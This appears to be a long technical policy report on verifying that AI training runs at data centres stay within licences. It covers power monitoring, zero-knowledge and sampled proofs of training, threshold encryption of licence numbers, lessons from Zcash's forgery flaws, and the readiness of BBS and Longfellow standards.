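Results from one chip in a laboratory may not hold for 16,384 chips in a working data centre. Ansari warned in April that no published study had measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms. An operator with 2,000 large jobs a year would have sixty cases to investigate if the method misjudged three per cent of them. Gargiulo also recorded 680 traces while trying four ways of disguising training as inference, the obvious trick for a customer with no licence.

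Larkfield has a licence, so it has no reason to hide that it is training. The risk is that it trains something its licence does not permit, such as a model of genetic sequences instead of a language model. Shavit points out that training for a beneficial purpose and training for a criminal one need the same hardware and may differ only in code and data. Training a genetics model with the same design as a language model would probably produce much the same power readings.

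The operator might also see other departures. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model generates answers and learns from their scores. If Larkfield declared a run as pre-training but the run spent half its time generating text, it would probably look partly like inference. This would be a reason to ask questions, though not proof of a violation.

To settle the matter, the operator could ask to see Larkfield's code and data. Larkfield would then reveal more than the licence ever contained.

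### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A *zero-knowledge proof of training* would let Larkfield prove what its chips had calculated without showing its code or data. Training repeats one step many times. In each step, the chips run the model on some examples (the forward pass), calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error (the backward pass), and update the parameters.

A model with one parameter shows what there is to prove. Suppose the parameter w is 2, and the model should answer 7 when given 3. It calculates 2 × 3 = 6, so its error is −1. The rule for the update is

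new w = w − rate × error × input,

and with a rate of 0.1 the new parameter is 2 − 0.1 × (−1) × 3 = 2.3. Larkfield commits to the old parameter, the example and the new parameter, and proves that they satisfy this equation. The commitment to 2.3 then becomes the starting point of the next step, so Larkfield cannot insert a different model halfway through. For a real model, the proof must cover trillions of such operations in every step, both forwards and backwards.

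The best results so far concern much smaller jobs than Larkfield's. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, present Kaizen, which proves the whole training history of an image-recognition network. Each new proof also confirms the previous one, so after any number of steps the result is one proof of 1.36 MB that takes about a tenth of a second to check. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* collects the reported costs of three newer systems for language models:

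| System | Model size | What it proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 10 million parameters | Every step so far | 22 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | One fine-tuning step | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Not reported | One fine-tuning step | 17 to 31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 13 billion | The finished model's score on a 512-token text | 41 to 131 seconds |

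VeriLoRA and Verifiable Fine-Tuning use a method called LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main model unchanged. Pre-training changes every parameter, so proving it would take more computation. Even with LoRA, VeriLoRA's proofs take about a thousand times as long as the training step. At that rate, Larkfield's chips would need 219 years to prove an 80-day run.

Proofs are computationally demanding partly because proof systems calculate with exact whole numbers modulo a prime, whereas AI chips are built for fast, rounded arithmetic, and partly because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 TB of chip memory in total. The job can run on a single 80 GB chip only because the software works through the model one layer at a time.

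*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of this computation by proving only that a committed model reaches a claimed score on texts that both sides know. The amount of computation therefore does not depend on the length of training. The operator could confirm that Larkfield had a working language model, but could not confirm that Larkfield's 80 days had produced it or rule out that it had also learned from forbidden data.

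### The June 2026 proposal

Shavit judged in 2023 that cryptographic proofs could not scale to the largest training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute to Baker and colleagues an estimate that proving a run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre's group argues that this applies only to proofs of the whole calculation, and proposes proving a random sample instead.

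The sample is useful only if Larkfield cannot change its records after learning which parts the auditor will check. The proposal uses three anchors to prevent this. All three rely on a *Merkle tree*, which is built by hashing items in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value, the root, is left. A developer can publish the root and later show that any one item was in the tree by revealing about thirty hashes, even if the tree has a billion items.

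1. **The training specification.** Before the run, Larkfield publishes a hash that fixes its model design, training procedure, dataset and starting parameters. The auditor then picks random examples from the dataset, and Larkfield carries out one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
2. **The network.** A device that the auditor controls hashes the messages that pass between servers during the run.
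3. **The intermediate results.** Larkfield's chips hash six sets of values in every layer of the model at every step, and Larkfield publishes the roots in a chain.

Without the network device, Larkfield could publish consistent hashes for a calculation that never took place. The device does not monitor the work inside each server, so checking that work requires the hashes of intermediate results.

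The auditor commits to a random number before training and reveals it once the chain is complete. This number determines which steps, layers and values to check. For each chosen step, Larkfield reloads its saved parameters, repeats the calculation, and proves in zero knowledge that the chosen values follow from the specification and match the published hashes. If one per cent of the values in a result are wrong, the probability of missing the error after checking 4,605 of them is about 10^−20.

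Larkfield can also commit to claims about the run in advance, such as a maximum number of FLOP, the type of training, or the share of the data that a public classifier may flag. Every later proof confirms that the run is still consistent with these claims. If the hash of the claims were in the job request, Larkfield's licence presentation would cover them too. The proof would also give the number of operations specified, about 4×10^25 FLOP, so the agency would not have to count 1.12×10^26 against the licence.

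The result for a claim about the type of training depends on the data check. Suppose Larkfield spent a tenth of its steps on genetic sequences that were not in its committed dataset. A check of the input data at a hundred random steps would miss all of those steps only about once in 38,000 attempts. If Larkfield had included the sequences in the committed dataset, the check would catch them only if the classifier recognised them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit for programs that fetch data from the web, where cryptography can confirm which website the data came from but not that the data is correct.

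### Estimates, exclusions and doubts

The headline figure of 2 to 10 per cent is an estimate, based only partly on measurements, for a $100 million run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the calculation repeatable | 1.6 to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5 to 1.5% | Estimated for optimised software; a simpler version adds 1.6 to 3.3% |
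| Storing the parameters of the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Estimated |
| Making the proofs | About 0.33% | Estimated from an assumed proving speed |

Repeatability is a problem because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on its order. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the chip works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts first. Chips normally add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so Larkfield would have to fix the order. The overhead rose from 1.6 per cent for texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2 per cent for texts of 8,192, so it could exceed the estimate in a run with longer texts.

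Comparing 2 to 10 per cent with 500,000 times the cost is misleading, because the two figures are for different guarantees. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of one full step, with sampled values, costs about $14,000. At that price, proving all 100,000 steps of a run would cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times the training budget. Their plan includes ten such proofs and about 10,600 smaller ones. They call this "detection-grade" verification, since an auditor who checks 1,000 of 100,000 steps has only a one per cent chance of finding the bad step if there is just one. That weakness matters less for licences, because training a forbidden kind of model takes many steps.

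The proposal covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every word. It excludes mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters at a time and include some of the largest current models. It also excludes reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and traffic between chips in the same server. Larkfield's job would qualify only if its model were dense, and the fine-tuning its licence also permits might not qualify.

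Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and identify the backward pass as the greatest risk. Nobody has proved it for a full language model in the rounded arithmetic that chips use, and if that can't be done, the protocol would have to be redesigned. Kaizen's proof for a model with ten million parameters does not resolve this, because the chips' arithmetic differs from the kind that existing proof systems handle. Splitting each layer across the chips in a server, a common method for large models, would also need new software, because the existing ways of making it repeatable cut the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89 per cent in the team's tests.

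Hardware faults could also cause false accusations. About once in every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. Larkfield's run could have between 300 and 3,000 such errors, and any one of them looks the same as tampering.

Separately, Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around monitoring devices like the network device until much more research has been done. The device would also have to belong to the agency or another trusted party, since it reads data that Larkfield would not want its operator to see.

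Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or mid-2029, if work on all these problems goes well. They estimate that building verification into new chips instead would take six to ten years. Larkfield's 2027 job would be too early for either. Until then, the best evidence about the type of training may come from Larkfield's employees. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, though the programmes' success depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are to the company.

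## What auditors need and how hidden licences can be opened

Someone may investigate Larkfield's training run years after it ends, perhaps because an employee reports a violation or the model causes harm. Investigators would have to find out which licence covered the run, what evidence the operator had of this, and who accepted that evidence. Different investigators would have different needs.

| Who asks | Typical question | Must they know whose licence it was? |
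|---|---|---|
| Licensing body | Did this licensee stay within its cap, and did anyone use the licence after its withdrawal? | Yes, for every job under that licence |
| Inspectors under an international agreement | Did every large job at this data centre have a valid licence? | No |
| National regulator | Did the operator make the required checks? | Usually not |
| Court | Who is responsible for this job, and did the licence permit it? | Yes, for one job |

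Harack and colleagues judge that international rules about data-centre computations cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Until then, inspectors would depend heavily on operators' own records.

If Larkfield signed the rental contract in its own name, a court can start from the contract. The court must still confirm that the licence used in the proof was Larkfield's, because a customer can borrow another company's licence.

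### The operator's records

For each job, the operator should keep

1. the job request, the customer account, and the name of the employee who accepted the licence check;
2. every presentation, byte for byte, including the weekly repeats;
3. the public inputs, meaning everything else that went into the check, such as the agency's public key, the operator's random number, the bounds of the range proof and the calculation that gave 1,122 units;
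4. the version of the checking software and the identifying hash of any circuit;
5. the revocation data of that day, with the agency's signature;
6. the receipt from any shared list against double use;
7. the bills and meter readings that show what the chips did.

With BBS, twelve weekly presentations would take up roughly 100 kB. Twelve Longfellow proofs would need about 4 MB.

The software version matters because correcting a circuit changes the *verifying key*, the data software uses to check a proof. The new software then rejects old proofs, even those made honestly. Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending vulnerability* (2026) reports that Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides payments with zero-knowledge proofs, had to replace its key in this way in June 2026. An auditor needs the old key to repeat an old check, and must also know whether the old circuit had a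 flaw.

A stored BBS presentation can convince a third party, because anyone with the public inputs can repeat the check and the operator could not have made the presentation without a licence. But it does not show when Larkfield made it. An operator that skipped the check in March could ask Larkfield in May for a presentation dated 1 March. The date can be established if the presentation header includes the agency's signature on that day's revocation data, which shows that Larkfield made the presentation no earlier than that day, and the operator deposits a hash of the presentation with an independent party the same day, which shows that Larkfield made it no later.

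A Longfellow proof is weaker evidence as long as the operator picks one of its random numbers, because a court could not rule out that the operator had told Larkfield the number beforehand.

Some privacy advocates consider this weakness desirable. *Response to ARF Discussion topics*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), lists deniability among the properties worth discussing for Europe's identity wallet. With a deniable presentation, the recipient could have produced the same data itself, so the data proves nothing to anyone else. That may protect a citizen from a website that leaks its records, but it would make an operator's archive useless as evidence in court.

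### Encrypting the licence number

An unlinkable presentation contains nothing that an auditor could look up. Cryptographers usually solve this by having the holder include its encrypted licence number, so that an auditor can later *open* the presentation. Traceable attribute-based signatures already work this way. Nobody appears to have designed such a system for AI licences, but the standard methods fit BBS well.

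The method uses an encryption scheme that Taher Elgamal published in 1985. The auditor picks a secret number z and publishes the point K = z·Y₀. For each presentation, Larkfield picks a new random number k and sends

E₁ = k·Y₀

E₂ = k·K + m·Y₁

where m is its licence number. The auditor multiplies E₁ by z, which gives k·K, and subtracts the result from E₂. This leaves m·Y₁. The auditor then calculates the same point for each of the forty licence numbers in the agency's register and sees which one matches.

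Operators cannot read the number or link two presentations, because each presentation uses a new k, which changes both points. But Larkfield could encrypt Oakmere's number or a meaningless value, so it has to prove that it knows a k and an m that satisfy both equations, and that this m is the licence number the agency signed. As with the committed cap, Larkfield uses the same blind for m in both proofs and sends a single answer. This adds 128 bytes to the presentation, and the operator refuses any presentation without a valid proof.

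### Splitting the key among five states

Whoever holds z can identify every licensee. Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to divide such a number among five parties so that any three can use it together, but any two learn nothing about it.

With arithmetic modulo 101, suppose that z is 42. It becomes the constant in a formula with two random coefficients:

f(x) = 42 + 17x + 8x²

Each state receives the value of f at its own number.

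| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 67 | 7 | 64 | 36 | 24 |

Three points determine a formula of this kind, so any three states can find the constant z. States 1, 3 and 4 would calculate 2 × 67 − 2 × 64 + 36 = 42. The multipliers 2, −2 and 1 depend only on which states take part. Two states together learn nothing about z, because every possible z has a formula that fits both of their shares.

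No party needs to know z, even at the start. Each state can make up its own formula, send every state one value of it, and add up the values it receives. Each state's total is its share. The sum of the five formulas' constants is z, and the states never reveal those constants.

Suppose that Larkfield's licence number is 23 and that it picked k = 10. Then E₁ is 10·Y₀, and E₂ is 16·Y₀ + 23·Y₁, since 10 × 42 is 16 modulo 101. To open the presentation,

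1. the auditor files a request with the job record, the reason and the legal basis, and each state enters it in a shared log;
2. states 1, 3 and 4 multiply E₁ by their shares, which gives 64·Y₀, 34·Y₀ and 57·Y₀;
3. each state proves that it used its real share, by comparison with a point it published when the states created the key;
4. the auditor combines the results with the multipliers, 2 × 64 − 2 × 34 + 57 = 117, which is 16 modulo 101;
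5. it subtracts 16·Y₀ from E₂, gets 23·Y₁, and finds Larkfield in the register.

The states never put z back together, so opening one presentation does not help anyone open another. The auditor learns a licence number but not the cap or the model plan. The auditor would have to request those from the agency, and another country's agency might refuse.

### Refusal, collusion and mass unmasking

The choice of three out of five is a compromise between two dangers.

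| States required | How many can unmask a licensee in secret | How many can block an opening |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If Larkfield's own government refuses to help, any three of the other four states can open the presentation without it. If two allies also refuse, the remaining two states cannot open it. A treaty could discourage such refusals by treating a job as unlicensed if its presentation stays closed for, say, thirty days after a valid request, so that refusing would harm the developer it was meant to protect.

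Collusion is harder to deal with, because three states can exchange their results in private and leave no record in the log. If three of the five are allies, the threshold does not protect their rivals. The states could instead divide z into two parts, z = z₁ + z₂, and split one part within each bloc. Every opening would then need consent from both blocs, but either bloc could also block it.

To make the log harder to bypass, each state could keep its share in a hardware module that responds only to logged requests, but the states would have to trust one another's modules. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that rival states have all inspected and that can run computations without revealing the inputs. The states could open licences there, but nobody has built such a data centre.

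Opening a presentation takes only a few multiplications, so three computers could open a thousand in about a second. Mass unmasking is therefore limited by access to the presentations, and operators should keep their own archives and hand over only the record that a logged request names. The states can also create a new key each year and destroy their shares of the old one when the legal retention period ends. Once three of the five have destroyed their shares, nobody can open that year's presentations unless a state has secretly kept a copy.

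As with traceable attribute-based signatures, a quantum computer would reveal everyone's identity. The AEPD argues that stored logs must never allow anyone to link users or learn hidden attributes, even with future computers. Licence numbers encrypted this way cannot meet that standard. Larkfield could instead give the operator a commitment that would hide its number even from a quantum computer, and send each state one share of the values that open the commitment. The operator's archive would then be safe, but five states would learn of every job as it started.

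### Zcash and the forgery nobody could see

Opening a proof shows whose licence is behind it if the proof is genuine, but may not expose a forgery. If someone finds a flaw in the proof system or steals the agency's signing key, operators will receive forged presentations that pass every check.

Zcash has had this problem twice. Its users can keep coins in a *shielded pool*, where zero-knowledge proofs hide who pays whom and how much. The proofs must also stop people from creating coins out of nothing. The Electric Coin Company (2019), which developed Zcash, reported that its cryptographer Ariel Gabizon discovered on 1 March 2018 that the proofs failed to prevent this. Zcash had taken its proof system from a 2014 paper whose trusted setup calculated some unnecessary values. Anyone who had these values could turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another. The same flaw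 in a licence system would let Fernhill turn a proof about its cap of 300 units into a proof about a cap of 5,000.

The files that Zcash users installed did not contain the extra values, but the published transcript of the setup ceremony did. Experts had overlooked the flaw for years. A researcher at Microsoft had found a different mistake in the paper in 2015, and the Zcash company's own attempt at a security proof had not exposed this flaw.

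Four people knew about the flaw while the company prepared a repair. They deleted the transcript, claimed this was an accident, and hid the repair in an upgrade planned for 28 October 2018. The company told the public on 5 February 2019. NIST's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019), the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists all versions of the software up to 2.0.1 as affected. An auditor of AI licences would need a similar list to know which stored proofs to distrust.

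For almost eight months, Zcash relied on proofs that four people knew could be forged. A licensing body in that position would have to choose between warning dozens of operators, any of whom might leak the news, and letting them go on accepting proofs that might be false. But unlike Zcash, it could ask its forty licensees to show their licences directly until it had repaired the system.

The second flaw was in a newer pool called Orchard, which opened in May 2022. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) explains that the circuit accepted false inputs to one of its elliptic-curve multiplications. Taylor Hornby found this on 29 May 2026 with the help of an AI model released the day before. He wrote a complete attack that created unlimited fake coins on a private test network. The developers repaired the circuit within days, but the flaw had been there for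 four years.

The 2018 flaw was in the proof system, while the Orchard flaw was in what Josh Swihart, who runs a Zcash development company, called the "handwritten rules", according to Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* (2026). A circuit for AI licences would also consist of handwritten rules, and far fewer experts would examine it than examined Zcash.

In both cases, the developers thought it unlikely that anyone had exploited the flaw. The Electric Coin Company noted that few people had the skill to find the first one, that many experts had missed it, and that the blockchain showed no traces of an attack. Wilcox and colleagues make a similar argument about Orchard, but concede that cryptography alone cannot settle the question. These developers had an interest in reassuring their users. The argument that experts missed a flaw for years is also less convincing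 when one researcher with a new AI tool can find it in a day.

The Block's *The time to prepare for a cryptographic breakthrough is before it happens* (2026) reports that a Zcash development team called in November for the pool that opened with the 2018 repair to be retired faster. The team was concerned that advances in mathematics could break the pairings that the pool's proofs rely on, though it described a practical attack as highly speculative. BBS also relies on pairings, so an agency using it should have a replacement ready.

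### Reconciling the totals

Zcash limits the damage from forgery by tracking how many coins enter and leave each pool. Amounts inside a pool are secret, but amounts entering or leaving are public. ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* explains that a pool can therefore never release more coins than have entered it. The Zcash Foundation requires every computer on the network to reject a block of transactions that would make a pool's balance negative.

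Suppose 100 coins enter a pool and a forger creates 30 more inside it. If the forger takes out 30 and honest owners take out 70, the count is still correct, but the remaining owners cannot withdraw their 30 coins. The rule protects the total supply, but it exposes a forgery only when the pool runs short and does not identify the forger.

The rule already covered Orchard. An upgrade on 28 July 2026 (the date given in Blockworks' *Zcash Token Transparency Filing*) also closed the pool to new payments, so its coins could only move out, most of them into a new pool called Ironwood. Galaxy Research, part of an investment firm that may hold Zcash, put Orchard's balance at 3.66 million coins, worth about $1.7 billion. By late November, Ironwood held about 85 per cent of all shielded coins, according to CoinGape's *Zcash Urges $300M ZEC Migration From Sapling Over Security Fears* (2026). If Orchard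 empties without a shortfall, that will not prove that nobody ever used the flaw, although Galaxy Research argues that it will. Some owners have probably lost their keys and will never withdraw their coins, so a forger could have taken out the same number without causing a shortfall.

Unused allowances would hide forged AI licences in the same way. Suppose the agency's forty licences add up to 60,000 units and operators report jobs totalling 34,000 units for the year. The total would look normal even if 10,000 of those units ran under a forged licence. It would exceed 60,000 only if the forger used more than 26,000 further units. A shared list of used serial numbers would not help either, since the forger could give the false licence new ones.

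Comparing the reports with actual use works much better. At the end of the year, each licensee gives the agency a signed statement of the compute it used. If the statements add up to 24,000 units and the operators reported 34,000, then no licensee has declared the other 10,000. Either someone forged a licence or a licensee understated its use, and the agency has grounds to open presentations. The method depends on operators reporting every large job. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Operators of small sites would then have to report as well.

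A thief with the agency's signing key could issue a false licence containing Larkfield's number, and opening a presentation of that licence would wrongly point to Larkfield. To prevent this, Larkfield should encrypt the secret number u from the hidden field instead of the licence number. Opening then gives the point u·Y₁, which Larkfield registered with the agency when it received the licence. The thief does not know u, so it cannot make a presentation that opens to Larkfield's point. This protects Larkfield against a stolen signing key but not against a flawed proof system, which might let a forger prove anything.

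If the agency uses an accumulator for revocation, a stolen signing key also becomes less useful, because every presentation needs a witness that only the accumulator's secret key can create. A thief with only the signing key could forge a licence but not its witness, so the agency should keep the two keys in different places, with different staff.

It could guard against a flaw in the proofs by requiring two presentations that rely on different mathematics, such as one with BBS and one with Longfellow. A forger would then need a flaw in both. This would double the number of circuits and programs experts have to check, but the extra computing time would be negligible for Larkfield.

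Inspectors could also pick a tenth of all presentations at random and ask the customer to show the licence itself to them, but not to the operator. A forger who made twelve weekly presentations would have a 72 per cent chance of being asked at least once. Honest licensees would lose little privacy if the inspectors worked for the agency, which has already read their licences.

A forged licence is easier to trace than a forged Zcash coin. Zcash hides the amounts, but the operator of a data centre can see 16,384 chips at work and has a contract with whoever is using them. Discovering a forged licence late does more harm, though, because a developer that has finished an unlicensed run already has the model. With fake coins, Zcash could close the pool and trap any left inside.

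### The argument over visible licences

A law could avoid most of these difficulties by requiring developers to show operators the licence number and the holder's name. If the agency published a register of both, an operator could check a licence in a minute. These checks would expose a stolen signing key much sooner than a yearly comparison of totals, since a forged licence would either be missing from the register or be listed under another company's name. An inspector could make the same check with a printed list, without understanding pairings.

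Supporters of visible licences also expect them to deter violations, because a developer whose name is on every job knows that investigators can trace it immediately. With threshold opening, a developer might hope that three governments will refuse to open its licence. This difference is small when the operator already knows the customer's name, but it becomes important if brokers rent the chips or developers lend one another licences.

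Visible licences also make it easier to hold operators responsible. An operator with a readable licence on file cannot claim that it misunderstood the limits, whereas one that accepted a false proof can truthfully say that its software reported a pass and that it could not check further. A regulator could respond by making the operator liable for skipped checks and missing records, and the agency liable for mistakes in the circuit it published. Operators would probably accept this more readily than a duty to interpret licences themselves.

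The case for hiding is strongest for the rest of the licence. If operators kept complete copies for auditors, each archive would accumulate competing developers' model plans and compute budgets, and a single theft would expose them all. An archive of BBS presentations would reveal almost nothing beyond the jobs themselves, as long as the key to any encrypted numbers stayed safe.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a general conflict in which laws such as the EU AI Act require that outsiders be able to audit AI systems, but companies need to protect the data and models under audit. The paper argues that this conflict weakens accountability and proposes zero-knowledge proofs as evidence of compliance, which it tests on audits of financial risk. This approach suits facts that a program can check, such as a cap or a date,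 but an auditor still has to read a model plan to judge whether it was honest.

The AEPD goes further and recommends zero-knowledge proofs by default, even for transactions in which users must identify themselves. Its reasons come from European law on citizens' personal data and do not carry over easily to a company that rents $63 million worth of chips. But its approach of revealing only what a particular use requires can also support showing the holder's name and licence number, since auditors and operators both have a use for them.

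## How ready the methods are

The methods that hide the most are the least finished. Standards bodies have completed the formats that use salted hashes, and governments issue documents in them. The methods that would let Larkfield prove its cap without revealing it consist of drafts, research software and a few early products. The table shows the status of each method, in most cases as of July 2026.

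| Method | Standard or draft | Independent security reviews | Implementations | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no query or job certificate | Standard signatures, but no agreed form for the reply | Decades of public study of the signatures | Many, for the signatures | Logins and web certificates |
| SD-JWT and mdoc | RFC 9901 (2025) and an ISO standard (2021) | Review by the standards bodies | Many | Government identity documents |
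| BBS | IRTF draft and W3C draft | Published security proofs; another panel review under discussion | Several | No national scheme known |
| Attribute-based signatures | Research papers only | None known beyond academic review | Research code | None known |
| Longfellow | Individual internet draft | Three | Two | Google Wallet; ready on Android in the EU's age app |
| Crescent and Vega | Research papers only | None known | One each | None known |

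### Drafts that have not become standards

A law can refer to a published standard, but a draft may change or lapse. Internet drafts expire after about six months unless their editors publish a new version. The latest version of the BBS draft by Looker and colleagues had an expiry date of 12 July 2026. Ten days later, *Crypto Forum Research Group Research Group Status* still listed it as active and unchanged. In that report, Sullivan, Melnikov and Smyshlyaev (2026), who chair the Crypto Forum Research Group (CFRG), the IRTF's cryptography group, also remind members that the IRTF is "not a standards development organisation". The IRTF can publish RFCs only as informational or experimental documents, so a regulator that wanted a full standard for BBS would need another body to adopt it.

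CFRG has a panel of ten cryptographers who give public, advisory opinions on drafts. The panel had nothing to review in July 2026. At that month's meeting, Bernstein and colleagues asked whether they should request another round of review for BBS.

The core of BBS is stable, but an AI licence would also need two extensions that are still changing. Blind BBS lets a licensee commit to a hidden cap, and pseudonyms let an operator total a customer's jobs. Bernstein and colleagues may merge the two drafts. W3C's *CCG Data Integrity 2026-01-16* (2026), the minutes of a January meeting, records that the editors had redesigned pseudonyms to withstand quantum computers by replacing the licensee's single secret number with several. A quantum computer then cannot link a licensee's pseudonyms as long as there are no more pseudonyms than secrets.

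Each internal change alters the *test vectors*, the worked examples that programmers use to check their software, which delays W3C's format for BBS credentials. W3C (2026) published that format in April as a Candidate Recommendation Draft, a late but not final stage. At the January meeting, Greg Bernstein said CFRG should have finished the core a year or two earlier, and complained that "as soon as you tell them to hurry up they slow down". The draft that describes BBS's curve had also lapsed. CFRG (2025) attributes this to a disagreement over whether it had to explain pairings, and the draft's editors planned to revive it.

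Longfellow is at an earlier stage. Frigo and shelat published a second revision of the draft on 22 July 2026, but CFRG has not adopted it. In November 2025 some members suggested setting the draft aside until an internet protocol needed it. Frigo and colleagues say the need is already urgent, and they now plan to split the draft into several documents. They have not decided which organisation should maintain the circuits, which would contain an AI licence's own rules.

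ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, is working on the same methods. It published a feasibility study, *Selective disclosure and zero-knowledge proofs applied to Electronic Attestation of Attributes*, in 2025. The planned follow-up specification, TS 119 476-2, was still in progress in July 2026, according to Bernstein and colleagues.

### What the security reviews found

Longfellow has had the most scrutiny of the newer systems, and the results show where an AI licence check would probably fail. The security firm Trail of Bits spent 4.6 weeks on it, and its report, *Google Longfellow* (2025), lists 13 issues, two of high severity.

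One of the two problems was that the software loaded a circuit without checking that it matched its identifying hash. Google's *Reviews* (2025) replies that the check is slow and that each verifier should run it once, when its system starts. If a data centre operator forgot to run it, an intruder could replace the circuit with one that accepts any cap.

The other was a text comparison in which the circuit took the length from the prover's hidden data instead of using the length the verifier knew. In a licence check, a developer might exploit this by declaring a length so short that the circuit compared only the start of a field. "Pre-training and fine-tuning of protein models" would then pass as "Pre-training and fine-tuning of language models", because both begin with the same words.

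David Cook of the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, found a third serious flaw only after that review. Suppose the signed part of Fernhill's licence takes 1,000 bytes and the circuit has room for 2,048. With padding, the document fills 16 SHA-256 blocks, or 1,024 bytes. Nothing after byte 1,024 affects the hash, so the agency's signature does not cover it. The circuit let the prover specify the position of each field but did not check that it was within the first 1,024 bytes. Fernhill could have made up a row with a cap of 50,000 units, written the row's hash at byte 1,500 and pointed the circuit there, and the signature check would still have succeeded.

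Google released a fix in October 2025. The circuit now checks that every position lies within the hashed bytes and that all later bytes are zero.

According to CFRG's minutes from November 2025, ISRG's work on its own version of Longfellow in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, had exposed 40 issues. That version is now complete, and its output matches Google's bit for bit. A licensing body that wants to find mistakes in a circuit should therefore pay a second team to build it independently, as well as paying reviewers.

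The remaining review, by Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues, covers Longfellow's mathematics but not its code. The company Ligero (2025) organised it. The reviewers conclude that the system has the properties a zero-knowledge proof needs. They also note that its security does not depend on certain conjectures about error-correcting codes, some of which other researchers had recently cast doubt on. Three of the four reviewers worked for Ligero, which shares its name with one of Longfellow's two main components, so the review is less independent than one by outsiders.

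Frigo and colleagues stress that none of the three reviews found a fault in the proof scheme itself, but a faulty circuit can still deceive an operator. The designers have since reported dozens of reviews by AI systems and machine-checked proofs for parts of the software, without giving the results. In *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi warn that many zero-knowledge proposals remain fragile in their soundness and when combined with other protocols. Combination is a particular concern for BBS, because a licence check would join its core to separate proofs about the cap, the site, the dates and the hardware key.

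### What the European Union chose

The European Commission has developed an app that lets people prove they are over 18. For the app's technical specification, the project evaluated several zero-knowledge schemes and chose the one by Frigo and shelat that became Longfellow. Frigo and colleagues quote the project's reasons, which are that issuers do not have to change the proof-of-age credential or how they issue it, and that an app can fall back on an ordinary presentation when the other side does not support zero-knowledge proofs.

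The first reason hardly applies to AI licences, because none exist yet, though the fallback would still be useful.

The choice also covers only the age app. For the EU's identity wallet, Bernstein and colleagues point to TS14, a technical specification for BBS-based credentials that already uses committed disclosure. TS14 lists proofs about ranges, pseudonyms, hardware keys and revocation as extra modules that the wallet would need. Frigo and colleagues, however, think that identity schemes cannot use BBS.

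Adoption has been slower than planned. In autumn 2025 the European Commission promised, in *Commission releases enhanced second version age verification blueprint*, to add zero-knowledge proofs to its age verification app before the end of the year. When it later declared the app ready, the proofs could be switched on in the Android version but were still missing on Apple phones, according to Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app*. Apple users would receive a batch of single-use credentials instead.

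The specification for the EU age-verification tool does not require anyone to use the proofs. EDRi's *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* points out that apps and websites "SHOULD" support them, which is a recommendation in a technical specification, whereas "SHALL" would be a requirement. EDRi, an association of European digital rights groups, campaigns for stricter privacy rules, but readers can easily check the wording in the specification.

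The same wording would be a serious weakness in an AI licensing law. An operator that also develops AI models would gain from not supporting the proofs, since its customers would then have to show their licences. The law would need to require every operator to accept a proof and forbid operators from asking for more.

The wider wallet project is moving from design to testing. Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0* describes a new version of the wallet's technical framework, with shared test cases for checking whether each country's wallet works as required. Those tests were still being developed, and the wallets were due in December 2026.

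### Why earlier systems failed to spread

Anonymous credentials have worked in software for two decades. IBM built Identity Mixer on the 2001 system by Camenisch and Lysyanskaya. Stefan Brands and his company Credentica created a competing system, U-Prove, which Microsoft bought in 2008. From 2010 to 2015 an EU research project, ABC4Trust, built a common interface for both and tested it at a Swedish school and a Greek university. Its software became known as P2ABC, short for privacy-preserving attribute-based credentials.

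In *Anonymous age verification*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Neuhaus (2026) explains why an EU project failed to turn P2ABC into a generally usable product. He recalls that the library had something like a thousand classes and hundreds of thousands of lines of code, which made it very hard to audit. It contained a lot of special code for the two places that had already used it, probably the school and the university, and the promised product did not fit the way the library worked. He says that IBM's researchers had freed the software from patent restrictions and that the principle seemed sound.

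This is one participant's memory and the size is approximate, but it fits the direction of newer designs. Frigo and colleagues report that the two main parts of Longfellow's proof software total fewer than 2,300 lines, not counting the circuits. The BBS modules that Bernstein and colleagues propose should also be easier to review than one large library.

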